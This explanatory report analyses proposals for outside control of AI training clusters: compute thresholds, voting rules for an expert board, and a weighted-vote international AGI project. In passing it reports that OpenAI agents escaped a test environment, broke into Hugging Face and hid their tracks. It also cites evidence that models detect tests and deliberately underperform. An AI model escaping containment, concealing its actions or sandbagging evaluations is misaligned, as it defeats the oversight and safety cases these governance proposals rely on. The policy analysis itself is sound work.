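# International and Democratic Control of Large AI Training Clusters: Proposals and Their Feasibility

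## What it would mean to control a training cluster

Proposals for international or democratic control of AI training would bar anyone from training a very powerful AI model until some wider body agrees. That body would be made up of scientists in some proposals, governments in others, and ordinary citizens chosen by lot in a few. Nearly all the proposals would apply this rule through hardware, because training the strongest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few places have that many.

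### Training runs and clusters

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. Chips pass enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. When the run ends, the developer can copy the weights and put the model to use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware and describes training as the most computation-intensive part of development.

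The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so developers join them with very fast networks. A group of chips linked closely enough to work on one run is a training cluster, and the building or campus that houses it is a data center. A data center does not always correspond to a single cluster. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that operators can divide one site among many users and tasks.

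OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives an idea of the scale. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) at a site in Texas, its largest run ever. PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and that there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

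### Why hardware is the handle

Chips are easier to govern than datasets, algorithms or finished models, which anyone who holds them can copy at almost no cost. A regulator has little hope of recalling the copies. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make chips governable: outsiders can detect large concentrations of them, owners can physically exclude people from using them, they are countable, and very few firms can make them.

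Detection works well for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite photographs, and often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. It reports that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table shows the five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's late-2026 data, along with their listed users. Capacity is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's speed.

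| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind | 637,000 |

The largest sites are hard to hide and very expensive. New Carlisle can draw 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, and Epoch AI put its capital cost at $35 billion when it was somewhat smaller than it is now. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page, so more than half was elsewhere.

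One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. TSMC also joins the processors to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A government with influence over those four firms could slow the building of new clusters almost anywhere, but that influence would not give it control over chips that customers have already installed.

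### Who has the compute

A commonly cited estimate puts about 75% of AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy forum AI Safety Connect, repeated it without naming a source in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* in September 2026. The first two numbers match Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters as of May 2025, so they were well over a year old by then. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, warns that the Chinese figures count only verified systems and are lower bounds. The 5% figure has weaker support, because Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes roughly that share, and for Europe rather than the EU.

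Newer estimates of China's share are lower. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects this and related estimates. Counted by owner rather than by location, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

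Smuggling probably explains a good part of the gap between 5% and 10%. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to 8 or 9%. China would still be far behind. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for example, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

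Europe is in a weaker position than its 5% share suggests because its capacity is scattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less compute than New Carlisle alone.

The United States and China together hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, according to the customs-based estimate. This limits every scheme of international control, because a body that neither country recognised would have authority over less than a fifth of that compute.

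### A threshold, worked through

No approver could review every training run, since even students do small ones on a single chip. A rule therefore needs a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a run needs approval. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the chips reach, and the length of the run in seconds.

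A cluster of 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would be roughly the size of the Astra cluster. In Epoch AI's data, 150,000 of these chips deliver a peak of 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ each. We assume they reach 40% of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. We also assume that the training run lasts 90 days; GPT-4's took 90 to 100, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

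100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ FLOP per second

10²⁰ × 86,400 seconds a day × 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Two of the inputs are guesses, so this is not an estimate of the compute Astra actually used. But the size is about right for a frontier training run. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The imagined cluster would cross it in about 12 days, but a developer could also reach it in 90 days with only 13,000 of the same chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, as Epoch AI's data imply, that smaller cluster would draw about 26 megawatts, well below the size at which sites become easy to find. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,300 chips could reach it in the same 90 days.

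The choice of threshold already matters. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and he repeated the company's call for a threshold of 10²⁵. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the number of operations per second the same chips can do, so a rule also has to specify how to count operations.

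### Why people want outside control, and why others reject it

The idea predates 2026, but that year's events made it mainstream. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a secure test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their tracks. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* describes the three parts of Amodei's plan, none of which gives an outside body a vote on a training run: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China.

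Supporters of such a vote worry first about losing control of AI. They doubt that a company can hold back alone, even if it wants to. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that if one developer pauses for a month, its rivals gain a month on it, and more once AI systems do the research, because the rivals' systems keep improving during the pause. So the rule has to bind all developers at once.

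Another concern is that whoever owns the strongest models may gain great influence over everyone else, and a handful of American companies own most of the hardware. Consent is also a concern, because a few executives are taking a risk that falls on the whole world. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which is good evidence of unease but doesn't show much about whom they would trust to decide instead.

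Opponents answer that delay would be harmful because stronger models could speed up medicine and science. Rodriguez replies that a halt to new training would leave today's models in use, and that most of their potential is still untapped. This answers only part of the objection, because anything that requires a stronger model would still have to wait for the approvers.

The danger of abuse seems harder to answer. A body that can stop anyone's training can also use that power to favour its friends, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. The Indian Express reports similar worries from across the technology industry. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, opposes restrictions that would let established laboratories control the frontier. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir objects to a small group claiming special knowledge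 and using that claim to justify restricting everyone else.

US President Donald Trump argues that if America slows down, China wins. This is a serious objection to a one-sided American pause, although America's seven-to-one lead in compute leaves some room for one. Chip counts are an imperfect guide to that room, since they do not show how close China's models are. Trump's argument is a much weaker objection to a rule that binds both countries, which is why many of the proposals are international.

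### Four questions for any proposal

Schemes for outside approval differ enormously in their details, but each has to settle the same four things.

1. Who selects the approvers? Governments, companies, investors, voters or a lottery could do it. Whoever appoints the members can look for people who will say yes, or no, so capture of the body can begin before it ever votes.

2. What voting rule do they use? Suppose a board has 15 members and a two-thirds rule. If a run needs two-thirds in favour, six members can block it. If the board needs two-thirds to halt a run, six members can keep it going. The same people under the same fraction give opposite results, depending on what happens when they fail to agree.

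3. What exactly do they approve? It could be the building of a cluster, the start of a run, its continuation past some checkpoint, or the release of the finished model. A late checkpoint gives the approvers more evidence, but by then a dangerous model may already exist, and somebody could steal it. Approving only final runs would also miss most of the work: they took roughly 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and experiments and other research took the rest. And since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, a rule must state whether the developer or the chips' owner has to apply.

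4. What happens if someone trains without approval? A fine may not deter a company that expects to win the whole market. Cutting off its supply of new chips would hurt more. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so on that trend a cluster that leads the world today will have less than a third of the leader's capacity a year from now. That penalty takes months to bite, however, and the imagined run above finished in 90 days.

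## An expert board that approves training runs by supermajority

One simple form of outside approval is a board of scientists who vote on each training run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs such a board for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do) and runs it as a single project. She neither predicts nor recommends this scenario. The board is one of her seven safeguards, and the project would need its consent before training or using a stronger model.

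The board controls only that project, so the government would first have to stop comparable training runs elsewhere in the country. It might do so by using the Defense Production Act to direct the necessary computing resources to the project, although she concedes that this use of the law is open to challenge. The board would have no authority over developers in other countries.

### Four votes on each model

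The board would vote at four checkpoints in the life of a model:

1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, the further training that improves particular skills and adds safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project's own staff start using the model, for example to speed up their research. The board could allow some uses and refuse others.
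4. Before the model gets wider permissions, meaning access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. They can take that step only if a supermajority of the board, such as two-thirds, votes in favour. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the fraction or the size of the board. A simple majority would be enough for low-risk, reversible matters such as a new testing method.

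Only the vote before pre-training decides whether a cluster starts work on a new model.

She wants civilians on the board, despite AGI's military value, and she wants the experts to have real votes. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that advised the President, but they weren't full members of the committee and their recommendations weren't binding.

Her preferred model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, are appointed in much the same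 way, but the law doesn't require any particular qualification.

The two bodies differ more in their powers. The Department of Energy must let the weapons-safety board into its facilities and must answer its recommendations, but it can reject them. The Commission's rules bind reactor operators. The AGI board would combine the weapons-safety board's expertise with the Commission's authority. An act of Congress would let it permit or forbid training runs and give it the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

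An expert board would work very differently from the control the US government exercised in June 2026. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI had already told senior officials its plans when the Commerce Secretary called to warn that more agencies had to sign off. A board created by statute would have known members and a known voting rule, and it would act before training as well as before use. It would also be harder to pressure, provided the President could not dismiss members who voted no.

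The board would rule only on technical safety. It could halt work on a model, but others would decide how to use AI strategically and whether to negotiate with a rival country after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role this way to keep too much power from concentrating in a small group. She admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, because fear of falling behind can lead members to tolerate more risk without noticing.

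Her own description of the board's job makes the line even harder to maintain. The board is supposed to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. Elsewhere she separates the team that estimates risk from the people who manage it because, she says, managing risk involves value judgements, and she counts the decision to train a model as management. The experts would therefore be making a partly political choice.

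### What a safety case has to establish

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where the developer has the burden of demonstrating safety. A reactor's developer, for example, must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the evidence might come from thoroughly understanding how the model works internally, or from mathematical proofs of safety. She would also require an emergency plan in case a danger appears after staff have started using the model.

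In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and safeguards (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward such subversion, strong testing does not bring it out, models have not tried it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If all four claims held up, a board would have a fairly good argument that the models were not secretly working against their developers.

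But all four are claims about a model that already exists. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the teams would have to base their case on weaker models and the security of the cluster. A new model's abilities sometimes surprise even its developers. So the board would have the least evidence at the checkpoint where it could prevent a dangerous model from being created.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that no one could yet write full safety cases for models much stronger than those of 2025, but that the project should stick to the standard anyway. If she is right on both points, the project will at some point be able to train a model that it cannot show to be safe, and it will have to wait. She accepts this and says that pauses are likely.

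Events since then mostly support her. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now writes safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), so it relies heavily on monitoring and sealed computing environments during training. These measures support a case that the model can't escape, which is weaker than a case that it would do no harm if it did. The case for containment also becomes harder to make as models get better at escaping, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped a secure test environment in July.

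In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI set that standard itself, judged whether it had met it, and could lift the hold at any time. The reviews it now requires go to an internal advisory group and a committee of its own foundation's board.

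### The price of a stricter rule

The classic argument for requiring more than a simple majority comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which future votes will go against him. He faces two kinds of cost.

External costs are the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against his interests. They fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him.

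The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the number of people who must agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs everyone's vote, a member can gain by holding out for excessive concessions, because the others can't turn to someone else as they could if they needed only half the group.

The best voting rule requires agreement from the number of people that minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, notes that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision costs mattered.

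The majority a person will want depends on what is being voted on. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could do them severe damage, because external costs stay high until almost everyone has to agree. Their example is changing the permitted use of a plot of land, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. A training run that could end in a loss of control looks like a far more extreme case of the same kind.

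The trade-off also appears among states. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who say that a larger required majority makes decisions harder to reach because more states must agree, but means fewer states can be outvoted and exploited. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) concludes that every major voting system is unsatisfactory in some way, and attributes this more to the difficulty of designing voting rules than to great-power politics.

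This theory only partly fits an expert board. The neighbours in the zoning case vote to protect themselves, but most of the people a disastrous training run would harm have no seat on the board. Honest board members all want to approve safe runs and refuse unsafe ones, but they disagree about which runs are safe. The case for a supermajority therefore has to depend mainly on how often experts are wrong.

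### The unilateralist's curse

Honest mistakes are dangerous when any one person can act on them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will see that, but it will still happen if even one of them overestimates its value enough to act. The outcome therefore depends on whoever overestimates the value most.

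Suppose each of N members has probability p of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and this climbs towards certainty as N grows. If the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single member goes wrong 16% of the time. With five members, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%.

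The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a real example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

AI development has the same structure, since several companies can each start a frontier training run on their own judgement. Commercial rivalry, which the model leaves out, presumably makes the problem worse.

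The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because one overly pessimistic member can block a good project. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could have returned from the dead if every object in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

Hastings-Woodhouse builds this reverse form into her project. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could immediately halt a training run through a designated contact person, who would be kept away from the model in case it had become good at manipulating people. False alarms would be common. If 500 employees each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising one in a given month, 39% of months would have at least one. But the employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need the agreement of more senior people. A mistaken alarm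 would therefore cause a much shorter delay than a mistaken refusal by the board, which could hold up a run for months.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote as one remedy. The outcome then depends on the middle estimate, so one wild error no longer decides it. In their calculations for five people, voting does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

They are less sure who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to carry out a project can skew the result, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this fault. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests independent research organisations and government testers instead. That helps, but expertise in AI risk is much less settled than in nuclear safety.

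### Nine voters, worked through

Suppose the board has nine members. When a run is unsafe, each wrongly approves it with probability 0.3. When a run is safe, each rightly approves it with probability 0.8. They judge independently. The chance that exactly k of them approve an unsafe run is the number of ways of choosing k members from nine, multiplied by 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ. If a run needs six votes, the chance that an unsafe one passes is the sum for six, seven, eight and nine approvals:

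0.0210 + 0.0039 + 0.0004 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

The same sum with 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.3 and 0.7 gives the figures for safe runs.

| Votes needed | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 98% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 13% |

The top row shows the unilateralist's curse, and the bottom row shows its reverse. Raising the threshold from five votes to six seems well worthwhile, because it prevents three-quarters of the wrong approvals and blocks only seven more safe runs in a hundred. Raising it from eight to nine blocks another 30 safe runs in a hundred but prevents almost no wrong approvals, since almost none remain.

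The right row depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong refusal. If half of all proposed runs are unsafe, raising the threshold from six votes to seven makes sense when a wrong approval is more than about 8.4 times as bad. Requiring all nine votes makes sense only when a wrong approval is more than about 730 times as bad, a ratio that someone who thinks an unsafe run could kill everybody may well accept.

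Even a six-to-three vote to approve a run leaves an 11% chance that it is unsafe, assuming the same even odds at the outset. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) compares voting rules with standards of proof and puts the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", at about 95% certainty. A board that wanted to be that sure would need seven votes, which would reduce the chance of error to 1.3%.

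The size of the board matters too. Both of the nuclear bodies have five seats, and on a board of five a two-thirds rule means four votes. That would let through 3.1% of unsafe runs and only 74% of safe ones, which is worse on both counts than six votes out of nine. (With at most three members from one party, though, no party could approve a run alone.)

Having four checkpoints makes a strict voting rule more likely to block a safe model. If the votes were independent, a safe model that needed six votes at each checkpoint would pass all four only 70% of the time.

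Unanimity has another weakness. Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who can block a project alone to weigh the others' agreement as evidence, because his refusal matters only if everybody else has said yes. In this example, again starting from even odds, eight approvals and one doubt favour safety by about 730 to 1, so a reasonable doubter would probably give way. But if every member reasons like this, the eight approvals reflect much less independent judgement than they seem to, and the tiny figure in the bottom row is no longer right.

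### When everyone relies on the same test

The results in that table depend mostly on the assumption that members judge independently. Nine experts who read the same safety case, based on the same tests, can all make the same mistake.

Suppose that in 20% of cases every member simply follows one shared evaluation, which errs 30% of the time. In the other 80% they judge independently as before. With six votes needed, the chance of approving an unsafe run becomes

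0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 8%

which is more than three times the original figure. A stricter rule hardly helps. Needing seven votes gives 6.3% and needing all nine gives 6.0%, because nine people who follow the same mistaken test are unanimous. Meanwhile, if the shared test passes safe runs 80% of the time, the share of safe runs approved falls from 75% with seven votes to 27% with nine.

The same point holds for juries. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit, so no jury of any size can meet a higher standard of certainty.

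Board members who all rely on the same test results could unanimously approve a model whose failures those tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests.

Deception by the model would be worse. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and deliberately underperform. If a model hid its abilities on the main test, it would mislead all nine board members at once.

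More evaluators would be more useful than more votes. If the members who follow the shared evaluation instead required two independent evaluations to agree, each with a 30% error rate, both would be wrong only 9% of the time, and the overall figure would fall from 8% to 3.8%. OpenAI is taking a similar approach by using four outside organisations. ITPro reports that one of them, Transluce, will look specifically for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. But the benefit depends on the organisations using different methods, and all four will work with access and information that OpenAI provides.

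### Trying again

If the board refuses a run, the teams can always change the safety case and apply again. An approval is usually final, because the teams have no reason to go back to the board once the run has started.

With six votes needed, an unsafe run has a 2.5% chance of passing each time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰ ≈ 23%

The attempts would not be fully independent. Members who found a fatal flaw in May will probably remember it in June, which makes 23% too high. But the teams also learn which arguments win votes, so they could improve the case without improving the model.

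The Hastings-Woodhouse design doesn't limit how often developers may resubmit a rejected training run. Banning resubmission would be too harsh, since safe runs sometimes fail and better evidence ought to count. Requiring more votes and limiting the number of attempts seems better. With seven votes needed and two independent attempts allowed, 0.9% of unsafe runs and 93% of safe ones would pass. Fewer unsafe runs and more safe ones would pass than with six votes and a single attempt. The board could also require new test results, not just new wording, before it votes again.

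### What happens when the vote fails

The example so far assumes that a run needs six of the nine votes to start. Suppose instead that a run continues unless six members vote to halt it. If each member objects to an unsafe run with probability 0.7, at least six object 73% of the time, so the chance that an unsafe run proceeds rises from 2.5% to 27%. More safe runs also proceed under this rule, 99.7% of them.

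Goodin and List explain that under an ordinary supermajority rule, one outcome is the default. It wins whenever the alternative falls short of the threshold, even if hardly anyone voted for the default. Critics call this arbitrary, since the default often couldn't win a supermajority either. For a training run, somebody has to decide whether the default is to stop or to continue, and that choice can matter more than whether the threshold is six votes or seven.

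A supermajority rule's bias toward refusal can be justified. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that special interests push spending laws through too easily, and that a three-fifths rule for new spending corrects for this. The same argument applies to an AGI project, whose staff and leaders have come together to build a stronger model. Hastings-Woodhouse expects their incentives to favour whoever is least worried about safety. The board can also reverse a wrong refusal a month later, but it might not be able to undo a wrong approval.

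Opponents can reply that delay also does harm. Under the six-vote rule, any four members can block a run, and they might use that power to bargain over something unrelated to safety. This objection is strongest when a refusal would last a long time, and would be weaker if the board had to publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind.

Goodin and List examine a voting rule with no default, in which either side needs a supermajority to win and there is otherwise no decision. They prove that no voting rule can combine a veto for minorities, equal treatment of both options, and a clear result whenever the votes are unequal. The two-sided rule lacks the last of these, and on the nine-member board it would leave about 25% of unsafe runs and 8% of safe ones undecided.

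Sometimes there is a sensible middle course. They give the example of a mild medicine, which the state might license if 90% certain that it works, ban if 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise allow on sale without official approval. OpenAI's decision in August to continue smaller experiments while its largest run waited was a sort of middle course, but it still stopped the large run. A cluster is either working on a run or not, so the law has to specify what happens when the board cannot agree.

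Hastings-Woodhouse's design mostly favours stopping. A model needs a supermajority to pass each checkpoint, and a supermajority to resume training after a pause. The President could order a halt alone, but the design gives him no equivalent power to start a run. The emergency procedure is less clear, because extending a pause also requires increasingly senior approval. If the board splits five to four in favour of resuming, it has neither the supermajority to resume nor a majority to extend the pause. On a cautious reading the run stays paused, but Congress would have to specify this in the act.

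## A joint international project with weighted votes

The expert board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would answer to one country. In a joint project, several governments would own the clusters together, divide the votes among themselves and forbid large training runs elsewhere on their territory. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an unusually concrete plan for one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

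The core proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum version of the proposal, he says he has also grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

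### Nine founders and a ban

The founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

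Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

Countries that stay outside but respect the ban would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and they would receive some equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

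The threshold already looks high. The imagined cluster of 100,000 chips from the first section would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so its 90-day run would not need approval. MacAskill expects the project to adjust the threshold over time.

The equity would go to four groups:

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
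| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals get no votes. MacAskill doesn't say how the eight founders would divide their 15%. They would average less than 2% each, and a small founder such as New Zealand could fall below the 1% of investment a country needs for a board seat.

### What 52% of the votes buys

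Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it would win these decisions even if all other countries opposed it.

A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States can block a decision alone, because all the other members together have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, because only five would remain. For example, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which together have about 1% of the world's population, could block a decision.

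Suppose first that countries buy the whole 23%. The United States then needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders have 15, so the nine founders can pass anything if they all agree. Even if China bought all 23% and won over every country in good standing, its side would have 33%, just short of the third needed to block a decision.

If companies buy the whole 23%, those shares carry no votes, and the American share of the votes becomes

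52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

which is more than two-thirds. The same is true on the project's first day, before it has sold any of the 23%.

| Points of the 23 that countries have bought | US share of votes | Further points the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | none |
| 1 | 66.7% | none |
| 10 | 59.8% | 6.0 |
| 23 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

These figures assume that countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. MacAskill is unclear on this because he lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. Without those votes, the United States would begin with 78% of the vote and would keep two-thirds until other countries had bought 11 points.

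In all these cases, only the rule that a certain number of founders must agree would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. That rule appears in MacAskill's description of the plan but not in the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the United States could start out able to pass every major decision by itself, including amendments to the treaty.

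This is probably a slip, because MacAskill says he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. The treaty could easily fix it by stating the number of founders or by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not the shares carry votes. The United States would then always need 14.7 percentage points from others.

### Who decides to start a training run

The draft treaty's list of major decisions omits starting a training run. It covers the choice of company, limits on the document that defines how the AI should behave, deployment, release of the weights, transfer of intellectual property, exclusion of would-be members, the good standing of non-members, amendments and enforcement. The word "include" introduces the list, so the members could add to it. Under the current wording, though, the United States could start any training run by ordinary majority.

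The same majority would presumably decide whether a member may train above the threshold outside the project. The United States could then approve an American company's run and refuse a British one. The treaty does require oversight of any such run, to check that the developer isn't giving the model the ability to automate AI research.

The allies would have one indirect way to influence training. Development must follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for building stronger models, and adopting the policy takes two-thirds of the votes. Once other countries had bought enough shares, they could block a policy that let large training runs start without specified tests. But MacAskill doesn't say who would judge whether a model had passed, and if that were an ordinary decision, the United States would make it.

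So the allies' clearest votes come only after training. Making the start of each large run a major decision would give them a clear vote beforehand, but it would also let any four founders delay a run. MacAskill wants quick decisions and a plan that the US government would accept, and this change would make both harder to achieve.

### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centers once they had produced AGI. Half of them would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches.

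If any founder could use its switch alone, even New Zealand could halt a training run that it lacked the votes to block. Mistakes would be a serious problem. If each of the nine founders had a 2% chance of wrongly using its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this arrangement. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but a small founder could no longer stop a training run. In either version, the switch is an emergency measure and is poorly suited to blocking one training run among many.

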